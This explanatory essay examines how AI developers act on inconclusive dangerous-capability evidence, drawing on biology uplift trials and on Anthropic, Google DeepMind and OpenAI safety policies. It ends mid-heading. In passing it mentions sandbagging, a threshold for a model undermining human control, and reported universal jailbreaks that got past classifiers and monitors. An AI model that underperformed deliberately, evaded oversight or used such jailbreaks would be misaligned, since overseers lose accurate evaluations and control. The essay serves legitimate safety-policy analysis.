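# Duties of AI developers to act on incomplete evidence of dangerous capabilities

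## What incomplete evaluation evidence is and what acting on it can mean

Companies that build advanced AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. Often the results do not settle whether the model has the ability, and the developer must still decide whether to release the model, restrict it, hold it back or warn somebody. Statutes and the law of negligence impose some duties that bear on this decision, and companies have promised others in their published policies. Scholars and claimants in lawsuits argue for more, which a court may or may not accept.

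An evaluation is usually meant to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model, or unauthorised actions by it, during development or after release. They include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and security around its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, sets its biological threshold at the point where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is how much the model improves what people can do.

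Google DeepMind's document is a safety framework, a developer's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards. The first such policy dates from September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them. METR found capability thresholds in nine and safeguards on deployment in all twelve. Only seven include a commitment on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds but make no commitment on elicitation.

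### Why a low score does not show that an ability is absent

A model that guides a novice through a dangerous procedure in a test has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the evaluators managing to bring it out. Evaluators can rarely tell from the score alone whether a failure is a false negative, a result that misses an ability the model has.

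*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory that illustrates the difficulty. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for hazardous content. These models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added in August. All three companies have since released stronger models.

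The main measure was completion of a core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed it (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes in total are very little evidence of whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or about two and a half times as likely. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, which suggests that the help was real if modest.

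The trial's most obvious limit is its sample size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Elicitation was also weak by the standards of a test of a model's maximum capability. Participants received four hours of general training in using AI, and 40% of those with model access never uploaded an image. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, errors that novices would struggle to notice. More practised users, or specialised software built around the models, might have got better results. (A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.) However, participants who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing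 task, so more prompting alone would probably not have changed the result.

Evaluation evidence is also incomplete because evaluators use proxy tasks instead of having volunteers make a weapon. Participants in the laboratory trial produced a harmless virus, in separate stages, in a room equipped for them. Making a weapon would also require obtaining materials and joining the stages together, and AI might help more or less with those parts than it did with the laboratory work. The choice of proxy can greatly affect the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), although one benchmark, on long-form virology, showed no gain. A developer who saw only this study would be alarmed,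 but might be reassured after seeing only the core-sequence result of the laboratory trial.

The last limit is testing time. The participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study the tasks at home, and gained access to some tasks only after finishing others. A determined attacker would not face these restrictions. No one knows whether another two months would have turned the AI group's lead in intermediate steps into finished sequences.

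Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. That warning seems right to me, but even a careful reader could forget that, because of the same limits, the trial is not evidence of a large hidden danger either.

### Four triggers for action

Given evidence like this, when a developer must act depends on which of four possible triggers a law or policy uses. To see how much these triggers differ, suppose that a framework set its threshold at a twofold uplift on a typical laboratory task (a figure invented for illustration).

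- The evaluation shows that the model meets the threshold. For this, the whole plausible range would have to lie above two. The range in the trial starts at 0.74, so a developer bound only by this trigger would have nothing to do.

- The model probably meets the threshold, meaning that this is more likely than not. The published interval allows a rough calculation. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve, the logarithm of the uplift has a mean of about 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the chance that the uplift exceeds two is about 13%. (The same curve gives an 85% chance of some positive uplift, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.) This trigger is not met either.

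- The developer cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold. Two lies inside the 95% interval, so at that level of confidence the developer must act. At 85% confidence it need not, because the same curve puts about 87% of the probability below two.

- Nobody has tested the model for the ability. For the mid-2025 models somebody has, at least with novices on these tasks. For any model released since, the trial is no test at all, and a developer would need either new evidence or an argument that the old result carries over.

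The choice between these triggers determines whether a weak test helps or hurts the developer. If a developer must act only once a danger is shown, it benefits from a small, careless evaluation, because wide uncertainty leaves the threshold unproven. If it must act unless it can rule the danger out, the same uncertainty counts against it, which gives it a reason to test well. But no finite test can rule out a danger completely, so the second trigger needs a stated level of confidence. Without one, it would apply to every capable model, whatever its test results.

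Company policies differ on this point despite their shared vocabulary. In the wording METR collected, Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, the most demanding of the four triggers. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant biological threshold and, according to its *System card* (2025), released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

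### Warning levels below the danger level

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by acting before a model comes near the threshold. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced "early warning evaluations" for this purpose, to be run often enough to detect when a model is approaching a dangerous level before it gets there. The current version of its framework (3.1, April 2026) works in stages.

The company defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it runs early warning evaluations and judges how close the model is to a critical level. If the model has reached an alert threshold, the company analyses the risk with internal and external experts and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but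 if the company concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to update the alert threshold.

Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels for significant but not severe harm. One of them, the level for stealth and situational awareness, uses the "cannot rule out" trigger. A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

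Google has used both alert thresholds and critical levels. In its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, reproduced in part in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, it places the model at the alert threshold for cyberattacks but below the critical level. For a newer model, Google added safeguards without proof that the model had crossed a critical level. It writes in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it did so because it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information.

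The protection a warning level gives depends on how far below the danger level it is set. The gap has to cover any ability a model may gain before the next assessment and any ability the last assessment missed. Google DeepMind cites the speed of progress between assessments as the reason for its alert thresholds, which it describes as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. It addresses missed ability separately: it tries to give models suitable tools and computing power during tests, but concedes that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation. If elicitation misses more ability than the gap covers, a model will reach the danger level before the alert is triggered, if it is triggered at all.

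Much also depends on the company's own judgement. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but finds little external accountability. Zvi has a similar worry about the whole industry. He says developers increasingly run a range of tests and then form an overall view, which works only if the people in charge take safety seriously.

### Whether the frameworks trust testing too much

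*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a more basic criticism. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, but they speak for themselves and not for the institute. They argue that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and that companies treat it as an upper bound. Later users may get more out of a model through better prompting or further training, so a score below the threshold does not show that the model's capabilities are below it.

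As part of their method, Collman and colleagues put back words that they think the companies left out. Where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose" severe risks, they insert "we assess to" before the verb. The added words make it clear that the policy provides for models that the company has found to be dangerous, but not for dangerous models that it has assessed as safe. Collman and colleagues also complain that none of the five frameworks they reviewed gives any probabilities, including the chance of failing to detect a dangerous ability. Those frameworks date from December 2023 to March 2025, and several have changed since. Yet version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework still deems a model acceptable for release, as far as these risks go, if the assessment indicates that it has reached no critical or tracked level.

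The best reply is that a developer can reverse the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how other hazardous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. A low score is then one piece of evidence, and the developer has to explain why it is good evidence. The paper's sketch of a safety case for an AI model includes a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus further training, and requires a new safety case once developments have used up the buffer. The sketch also nominally meets the demand for probabilities by defining unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

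In practice the reply only partly succeeds. Google DeepMind requires a safety case once a model has reached a critical level, so a model that its tests wrongly place below that level never gets one, which is the case that worries Collman and colleagues. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 did better by calling for an affirmative argument that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. But critics cited by Buhl and colleagues say that a poor safety case creates false assurance, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Arguments about known dangers also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The objection from Collman and colleagues supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. It is a strong reason not to treat a low score as clearance, but a much weaker reason to reject a policy under which the developer must act unless it can rule out a danger to a stated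 level of confidence.

### Four kinds of action

What a developer should do once a trigger is met is a separate matter, and the options differ greatly in cost.

A developer with incomplete evidence can test further, with more participants, better elicitation or tasks closer to the real danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* offered more precise evaluations as an alternative to a halt when a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready. More testing protects the public only if the developer restricts the model in the meantime, because otherwise the model stays in use while the response is delayed.

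A company can add safeguards of varying strictness, such as tightening security around the weights, blocking a class of requests, or releasing the model only to a small group of trusted testers. Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company judge that its own release adds little risk if a rival's similarly capable model is already public with weaker protection.

A developer can respond by withholding a release or halting development. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA have them only for halting development. The difference matters for a model that could be stolen, or could act without authorisation, before release.

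Finally, a developer can report what it has found to a government, to other developers or to the public. Reporting has one of the strictest triggers in Google DeepMind's framework, although it burdens a developer much less than a halt. The company "aims" to share information with authorities if it assesses that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A finding that it cannot rule out that level is not enough by itself to meet this condition.

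There is no good reason to require the same level of evidence for all four actions. Further testing and a confidential report place little burden on the developer and leave it free to change course, so being unable to rule out a danger seems enough to justify them. Halting development is a much greater burden, and a developer can reasonably ask for stronger evidence first, unless the potential harm is so large that even a 13% chance of it is too much.

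Legally, it also matters what the developer knew. Actual knowledge is what a person or company in fact knows. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it, often described as what the company "should have known". Imputed knowledge is knowledge held by an employee or agent that the law attributes to the company. Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. When tests are inconclusive, whether a developer has the required knowledge depends largely on which fact it must know. A company that has read a result like the laboratory trial's has actual knowledge that it cannot rule out the danger, but it does not know that its model is dangerous.

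## Anthropic's decisions on biological-weapons evidence since Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards without having determined that the model needed them. All the company's earlier models had run under the baseline safeguards, ASL-2. The policy behind the decision was voluntary, and Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying.

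### What the policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. A model reaches the policy's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. Anthropic compares that help with what the same people could have done with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

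The policy required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even after any unsurprising improvements that a moderately resourced group could make through better prompting, software or further training. Anthropic had to identify the most likely routes to serious harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills for them. It also had to try to elicit those skills from a version without safety training, as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much scores might rise before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", even without proof that it had, by applying ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4.

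When Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3, it meant that it had failed to make the case for staying at ASL-2. This is the "cannot rule out" trigger without a stated level of confidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. In a later account, Anthropic wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help novices, but still did not say how confident it needed to be.

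Anthropic also described the decision as more optional than it was. Its announcement said that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the policy requires stronger safeguards when the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, as was the case with Opus 4. The system card lists ASL-3 as "required". The difference matters because a company has to justify dropping a safeguard that its own policy requires, while it can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it likes.

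### The weapons-planning trial

The most informative test was a trial with human participants. According to the system card, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other participants also had either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 with safeguards removed. Sonnet 4 is a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day as Opus 4. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

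Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group scored 25% on average, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% (an uplift of 2.53 times), and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.70 times). Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Opus 4's result in the trial was therefore below the maximum that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

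That was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic gives margins of 13 percentage points on the control and Opus 4 scores and 11 points on the Sonnet 4 score. If these margins describe the spread between participants, in groups of about nine, a rough calculation (treating the logarithm of the uplift as normally distributed) gives about a 29% chance that Opus 4's true uplift exceeded 2.8, and under 1% for Sonnet 4. If they instead describe uncertainty about the averages, the chances rise to about 43% and 20%. Treating the two models differently is easy to defend in the first case, but in the second, Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite about a one-in-five chance that its true uplift exceeded 2.8.

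The trial measured planning on paper. Anthropic concedes that such trials are much weaker proxies for a real attack than the figures suggest, because they leave out materials, persistence and practical skill. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did test practical skill and found no clear gain. That result does not make the 2025 precaution a mistake, because Anthropic had no such evidence at the time and the trial was too small to rule out a real effect.

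Few other developers had even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

### The other tests and Claude Sonnet 4

The rest of the evidence on novices was mixed. In two virology tasks, the models used software tools to work on the designs and laboratory protocols needed to acquire a dangerous virus.

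| Evaluation | Levels Anthropic used | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, threshold indicated above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model matches experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

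Opus 4 passed the upper level on one virology task. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned the models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". However, it did slightly worse on the knowledge questions than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and evade the screening that DNA suppliers use. A multiple-choice virology test was inconclusive because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the average expert on it.

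Epoch AI asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether the evaluations supported the ASL-3 decision. The evaluations fall well short of showing that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon. But the policy did not require them to show this, and given an 83% score and a 2.53-fold uplift, nobody could honestly have claimed strong evidence that the model lacked the skills.

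The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's policy of ruling danger out. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 because its gains over Sonnet 3.7 were modest, its uplift was lower and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to the older model. Yet both its virology scores fell between the lower and upper levels, which by Anthropic's own scheme required further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model remained below the upper level, which would indicate danger, but under a policy of ruling danger out, the lower level is what matters. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the one released. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. ASL-2 may well have been right for Sonnet 4, but Anthropic came closer to asking whether the tests had demonstrated a danger than whether they had ruled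 one out.

### Why the evidence did not trigger ASL-4

A model reaches the next threshold, CBRN-4, if it can substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already has experts, for example by designing new weapons. Evidence that novices write better plans with a model's help is of little use in judging this, so the same trial could make it unclear whether a model has reached the previous threshold without changing the assessment for CBRN-4.

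Anthropic ran separate tests to rule out CBRN-4. On questions about engineering harmless organisms in unusual ways, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the threshold under which Anthropic would rule out the danger. Results on the other two were less clear, partly because models could find some answers in published research. One outside expert spent two days discussing weapon design with the models and concluded that Opus 4 gave some help in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7.

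Anthropic concluded from this that it could "confidently rule out" CBRN-4. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and much of it is a comparison with the previous model. Anthropic warns that the creative biology questions are subject to a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. It declined to treat that test as a strong reason for ruling out ASL-4. The same caution applies to the expert's comparison with Sonnet 3.7.

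### The safeguards and how Anthropic could lift them

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of biological-weapons content. They mostly target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, because Anthropic expected an attacker to need help over many long exchanges. Slower monitoring systems look for what the classifiers miss, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Vetted users can get exemptions for legitimate work.

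Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. An employee who wants access needs a second person's approval, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. The controls are meant to stop criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically targets the company.

Anthropic was already building ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had determined they were necessary. The safeguards were therefore ready when the tests on Opus 4 proved inconclusive, so acting on the result probably added little delay.

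If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, version 2.2 required Anthropic to first use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. The release of Claude Opus 4 did not test these more demanding commitments, although *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, by the TIME journalist Perrigo, called it the policy's "first real test".

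Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. Its policy, however, allowed ASL-2 only for models sufficiently far below the threshold, so a model just under it would meet the announced condition but not the policy's. Anthropic kept the classifiers and, by June 2026, had put them on all its recent frontier models.

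### The complaint that Anthropic had loosened its promises

On the day of the release, Obsolete's article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include "warning sign evaluations" that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4. Anthropic now had a model under ASL-3 but no such evaluations.

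A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

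Anthropic wrote in its March 2025 changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise, reasoning that thresholds do not come in neat levels. Obsolete amended its article to point readers to this disclosure, so "quietly" is unfair, or at least overstated. Anthropic did loosen its policy, though. Version 2.2 defines CBRN-4 but leaves the content of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". Warning-sign evaluations would have committed Anthropic in advance to how close to ASL-4 was too close. Without them, it relied partly on a test with no clear pass mark to rule out ASL-4.

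Version 2.2 also removed the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand "sophisticated insiders", meaning people inside the company who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger from novices depends on many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely through a jailbreak than through theft. But a single thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

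### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the policy's whole structure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit" to follow alone.

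Anthropic made its pledge to pause conditional. It now promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. For now, Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not speed up AI research this much would not trigger either promise.

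A footnote in version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 made that exception the norm. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom every company has without a policy.

Version 3.0 also removed the "cannot rule out" default, Anthropic's promise to act as though a model had crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise. This change matters more for incomplete evidence. Anthropic will instead discuss in regular Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The duty to make a strong argument for safety is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's argument about competition is a reasonable case against pausing unilaterally, but a weaker case against the old default, which in May 2025 had led only to classifiers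 and better security. Version 3.0 also omits the earlier promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2, although Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate documents.

For biology and chemistry, the new policy has two thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in later system cards. CB-1 is close to the old novice threshold, and Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that reach it. In version 3.0, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors, "for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams", produce new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic would then extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding and include security that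 even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat.

### Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with additional safeguards and gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5 with relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

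Whether those statements are consistent depends on the wording of CB-2, which Anthropic had changed two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model meets the threshold in version 3.3 of the policy only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. A model can greatly help a well-resourced team without being able to replace such specialists. Under the February wording, significant help to a capable team was enough if it extended to new weapons of the necessary scale. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but Anthropic writes in its version log that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the danger more closely.

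There is a decent argument for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague enough to cover almost any model that is useful to biologists, and if rare expertise is what limits the development of new weapons, the threshold should measure whether a model supplies it. The timing is still awkward, because Anthropic raised the threshold just before publishing its least certain judgement, though nothing in these documents shows that it did so to get the answer it wanted.

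Anthropic acted on its uncertainty by giving Fable 5 new classifiers for biology and chemistry on top of the ASL-3 ones. Where its safety classifiers trigger, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that models of this class pose a "substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" and that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious, even though they would sometimes block harmless requests. These measures are close to what Anthropic promised in version 3.0 for a model that had crossed CB-2. A formal finding would probably have mostly added public pressure, because Anthropic would then have had to discuss whether it met its own recommendation on security.

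Anthropic had also taken extra precautions under the old policy without declaring a threshold crossed. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised with an earlier release.

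Anthropic has not applied the "cannot rule out" rule consistently, although its safeguards have been more consistent than its findings. It followed the rule closely when assessing whether Opus 4 could help novices, and more loosely for Sonnet 4 and for the CBRN-4 threshold. By June 2026 the rule was no longer in the policy. If version 2.2 had still applied, Anthropic would have had difficulty presenting a "much less clear judgment" about a model that can significantly help well-resourced actors as strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills. It would probably have had to treat the model as ASL-4, and version 2.2 had never defined the safeguards for that level.

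Later judgements follow the June pattern. In July Anthropic again compared a new model with an earlier one, describing Claude Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect the same month. In the September card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic again found CB-1 capabilities but placed the model short of CB-2, now described as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It held this view "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. "Some uncertainty" sounds milder than "much less clear", but neither phrase specifies a probability, so the wording alone does not show whether Anthropic had become more confident over the summer.

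## OpenAI's decisions on cyber evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

In 2026, OpenAI twice acted on the principle that a developer should treat a model as dangerous when it cannot show otherwise, both times because of what its models could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework does not set this default, though Anthropic's policy did until February 2026. That month, OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without proof that the model needed them. In August, it held back work on a more capable model, Astra, more than three weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached the highest danger level in its policy.

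### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring people in the thousands, or causing economic losses that run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Level | What the model can do | What the framework requires |
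|---|---|---|
| High | Remove a bottleneck that limits the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls during development, safeguards against misuse for outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale use inside the company |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release |

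Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

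OpenAI accepts in the framework that one round of testing gives a lower bound on a model's ability, the point Collman and colleagues accuse developers of missing. But the framework also lets the Safety Advisory Group clear a model because its automated scores fell short, so the concession may make little difference in practice.

Two provisions deal with uncertainty. If a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards before making a formal finding. Models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical need additional safeguards during development. OpenAI does not state how confident it must be for either provision to apply. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical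 one extremely high.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was already planning as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI gave "rule out" a more exact meaning than Anthropic had. It reasoned that past attacks causing severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery.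 It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on it. OpenAI can rule out High if a model fails any of the three, because the model then lacks a skill that a severe attack needs. Passing all three does not show that a model could carry out such an attack, but it means OpenAI can no longer rule out High.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the tasks three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. The gap was much larger on simulated networks, which test whole operations. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight, although a model needed only one success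 in 16 tries to pass a scenario.

Some of the outside evidence was more reassuring. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. The model scored 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, below both earlier models in the comparison. OpenAI could have cited these results to justify rating the model below High, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

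OpenAI was less cautious in deciding whether its safeguards were good enough. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and penalised accounts that kept seeking dangerous help. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities by default, and OpenAI asked for proof of identity only from people who often used the riskier ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests with 200 tries allowed. Testers recruited by OpenAI found six complete universal jailbreaks of the monitoring system. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that it could still detect and ban the people using them.

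### Whether a precautionary rating brings every safeguard

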